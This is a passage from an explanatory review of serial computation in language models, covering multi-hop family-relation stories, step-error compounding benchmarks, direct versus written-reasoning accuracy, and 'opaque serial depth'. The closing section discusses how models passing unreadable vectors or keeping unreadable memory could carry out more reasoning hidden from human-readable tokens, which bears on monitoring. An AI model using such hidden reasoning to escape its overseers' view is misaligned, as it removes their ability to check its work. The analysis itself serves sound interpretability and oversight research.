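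The method that replaced guessing follows one link per layer after the first. The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, the second finds the middle item, and the third finds the final one. Guo and colleagues point out that this method needs *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops. Pointer doubling also needs three layers for two hops, so the experiment can't show which method a model would learn if layers were limited.

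The pretrained models needed only a few steps of fine-tuning to stop guessing and answer correctly, so their original scores reflected the method they were using rather than the number of hops their layers could support. The larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested didn't show this failure, and had perfect accuracy at two hops even with 16 decoy chains.

### Whether longer chains use more layers

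Curth and colleagues looked inside pretrained language models to see whether they use more of their layers on stories with longer chains of family relations. The stories come from a program called CLUTRR. In one five-hop story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The story ends "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model has to continue with "grandson". The main tests used stories of two to ten hops and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

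The number of hops overstates the difficulty of many of these stories. Jim, Adrian and Juan are all brothers, so the last two links in the example don't change the answer. The family trees cover only three generations, and longer stories necessarily contain more siblings.

Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through every network. In most small models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In some larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it rose several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

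They then used activation patching to follow a single relation through the network. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original activations at one word and one layer. If restoring them at the changed word brings back the original prediction, later words haven't yet picked up the information by that layer. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word in earlier layers. It also reached the final word earlier on average, though not in stories with a wider range of relations.

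Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They adjusted only the attention weights in some models, using LoRA, and every weight in others. Both groups learned to solve new stories of the lengths seen in training, but they used their layers differently.

| | LoRA on attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the right answer appears | About the same for all lengths | Later for longer stories |
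| Layers that combine information from different words | More for longer stories, within about the same range as before fine-tuning | More for longer stories, and a much larger part of the network |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Less accurate |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

The fully fine-tuned models give the clearest evidence that harder cases use later layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models also generalised worse because they already used all their layers on the training lengths, leaving none for longer stories. The LoRA models had to work around the early layers, which still processed individual words as before. Both kinds of model began combining relations at later relation words in the story, such as "brother" or "father", before reaching the final question, as a parallel method would require. But the patching doesn't show how many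 relations a layer combines, so it can't distinguish a scan from a slower method that covers a few links at a time. For the permutation task, however, Li and colleagues found scan-like patterns in fine-tuned Pythia models.

### Errors that build up over written steps

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, measured how accuracy falls when models write out every step. They used three families of tasks, each with 5 to 50 steps:

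- *Grid:* apply rotations, shifts and swaps to a 3×3 grid.
- *Variables:* keep track of seven variables that hold different digits while operations change them.
- *Alliances:* add alliances and rivalries among ten agents one at a time, and update every relation that each addition implies.

The study tested each of five models on 40 problems per length, for 6,000 trials in total. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are much less capable than those of late 2026, and none was a specialised reasoning model.

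Chapra and colleagues summarise each model's performance on a task with one number, the retention *p*. They define it as the probability that the model computes the next state correctly, given that the current state is correct. If *p* is the same at every step, then

probability of N correct steps = p^N

With a retention of 0.98, a model completes 10 steps 82% of the time, 50 steps 36% and 100 steps 13%. It has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps. A small improvement in retention makes a large difference over a long chain. With a retention of 0.99, the model would complete 50 steps 61% of the time.

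They estimate *p* by fitting this curve to the share of correct final answers at each length, rather than by measuring how often individual steps are right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted values are 0.929 on the grid, 0.987 on the variables and 0.863 on the alliances. The table compares its measured accuracy with the accuracy these values predict.

| Steps | Grid, measured | Grid, predicted | Variables, measured | Variables, predicted | Alliances, measured | Alliances, predicted |
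|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 69% | 98% | 94% | 35% | 48% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 90% | 88% | 5% | 23% |
| 25 | 20% | 16% | 80% | 72% | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 10% | 3% | 55% | 52% | 5% | 0.1% |

The curve fits well on the variables task. On the other two tasks, accuracy falls faster than predicted at first and then levels off. One would expect this if some problems are much easier than others, or if some correct answers to long problems are lucky guesses.

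Some correct answers are clearly due to luck. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers came after an error in the written steps. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variables task, 21% on the grid task and 56% on the alliances task. Chapra and colleagues checked 20 such alliance answers and found that none used a valid alternative route. The fit counts these answers as correct, which raises the estimate of *p*.

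Chapra and colleagues argue that the formula is too optimistic because one error corrupts all the steps after it. But by their own definition, a chain has already failed at its first error, so later errors can't lower the probability that every step is right. A bigger problem is that retention may not be constant. It could fall as the text gets longer, or differ between kinds of step.

A single written step can also contain several dependent steps. On the alliances task, one new alliance can imply a second relation, which implies a third, so a single update may require a search through a graph. A model that doesn't write out the intermediate relations can still run into the limit on dependent steps within a forward pass. This may be why every model did so badly on the task. Asking Claude to restate all the relations after every operation left its accuracy on 15-step problems at zero, while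 a format with a numbered slot for each agent raised it to 20% (4 of 20 problems).

### Direct against written answers

Newer models also do much better when they write out their reasoning. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested them on four-option multiple-choice questions that each chain four simpler questions, at least one of which requires a calculation. GPT-5.4 got 49% right when it answered directly and 71% when it reasoned in writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 55% to 73%.

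Across the models, direct answers were only about 60% accurate even on questions whose four parts the models could answer separately. Writing before answering raised accuracy on these questions by 22 percentage points, but it did not help when the models got three of the four parts wrong.

The models made more errors on later steps, mostly because the last part was harder than the others rather than because earlier mistakes carried over. In direct answers, they got the last part wrong 28.3% of the time when given the correct earlier answers and 33.0% of the time when they had to use their own. A single retention figure would hide this difference and could make an unusually difficult last step look like gradual decay.

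*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared the accuracy of three models on five common benchmarks when they answered directly and when they answered with written reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the two accuracies in that order.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
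| MATH (competition problems) | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

Writing out steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics, but by almost nothing on MMLU or ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had predicted that it might reduce accuracy on these two benchmarks, but it did not. Models may already have seen many of the benchmarks' questions in training, so the small gains don't prove that the questions need little computation.

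The only large loss is Qwen2.5-7B's 29-point drop on HumanEval, which Kurtulush does not explain. HumanEval was a poor test of direct answering because the model could use up to 256 tokens to write its program. The 32-token limit on GSM8K left little room for written working but still allowed up to 32 forward passes.

The gap between direct and written answers widened with the number of steps. On GSM8K problems that take up to three calculations, Qwen2.5-32B answered about 54% correctly without writing. This fell to 18% for four to six calculations and to 7% for seven or more, although the last group had only 14 problems. Accuracy with writing stayed above 91% in all three groups. Writing still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, so memorised answers can't account for most of the effect.

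Kurtulush attributes the gap to a limit on serial computation and classes both mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, like Rule 110. But short chains of arithmetic are often easy to regroup. "Double the number and add 3" followed by "multiply by 5 and subtract 1" is the same as "multiply by 10 and add 14". Models may fail to answer directly because they never learned to combine steps like this, rather than because the steps must happen in order. Problems with more calculations can also be harder to understand. Writing out the steps gives a model both more computation and a place to store results, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

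In support, Kurtulush cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with a fixed number of layers fails at some chains of functions. But for the models in this study, the theorem applies only to prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens.

### Opaque serial depth

A different approach is to calculate the most serial computation a model could do without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the model's opaque serial depth. They define it as the length of the longest computation between two human-readable points, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same work. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so opaque serial depth measures the serial computation behind a single token.

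For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output takes nine rounds, though most people would describe it as having two or three layers. The first hidden layer takes two rounds, one to multiply and one to apply the activation function. The second takes four, because it also has to add four numbers in pairs. The output takes three.

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, with an input of *T* tokens, the upper bound is

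4370 + 8 · log₂ T

At the maximum input length, this gives the 4,490 rounds mentioned earlier. The formula for the largest model is 11322 + 20 · log₂ T. Nearly all the depth is therefore present even for short inputs. Much of it comes from summing the entries of long vectors. Adding a thousand numbers, for example, takes ten rounds but does not amount to ten steps of reasoning.

These figures are upper bounds because Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that performs the model's computation, and a shallower one may exist. For the smallest model, their automatic calculation gives 5,728 rounds and their hand calculation gives 4,490, because the hand calculation merges some operations that the automatic one counts separately.

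The bound also doesn't show how much of this depth a model has learned to use. A model is guaranteed to need written intermediate steps only on tasks that require more rounds than the bound allows, which for the smallest Gemma 3 model means more than 4,490 unavoidable rounds. Other pretrained models fail on chains of six links, which pointer doubling could cover in three rounds of lookups once the links are in place.

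Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. If a model fed its final vectors back in as input instead of writing tokens, and people couldn't interpret those vectors, its opaque serial depth would grow in proportion to the number of times it did this, much as a recurrent network's depth grows with input length. If a model could store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and continue working on them in later conversations, its number of layers and input length would not limit its depth.
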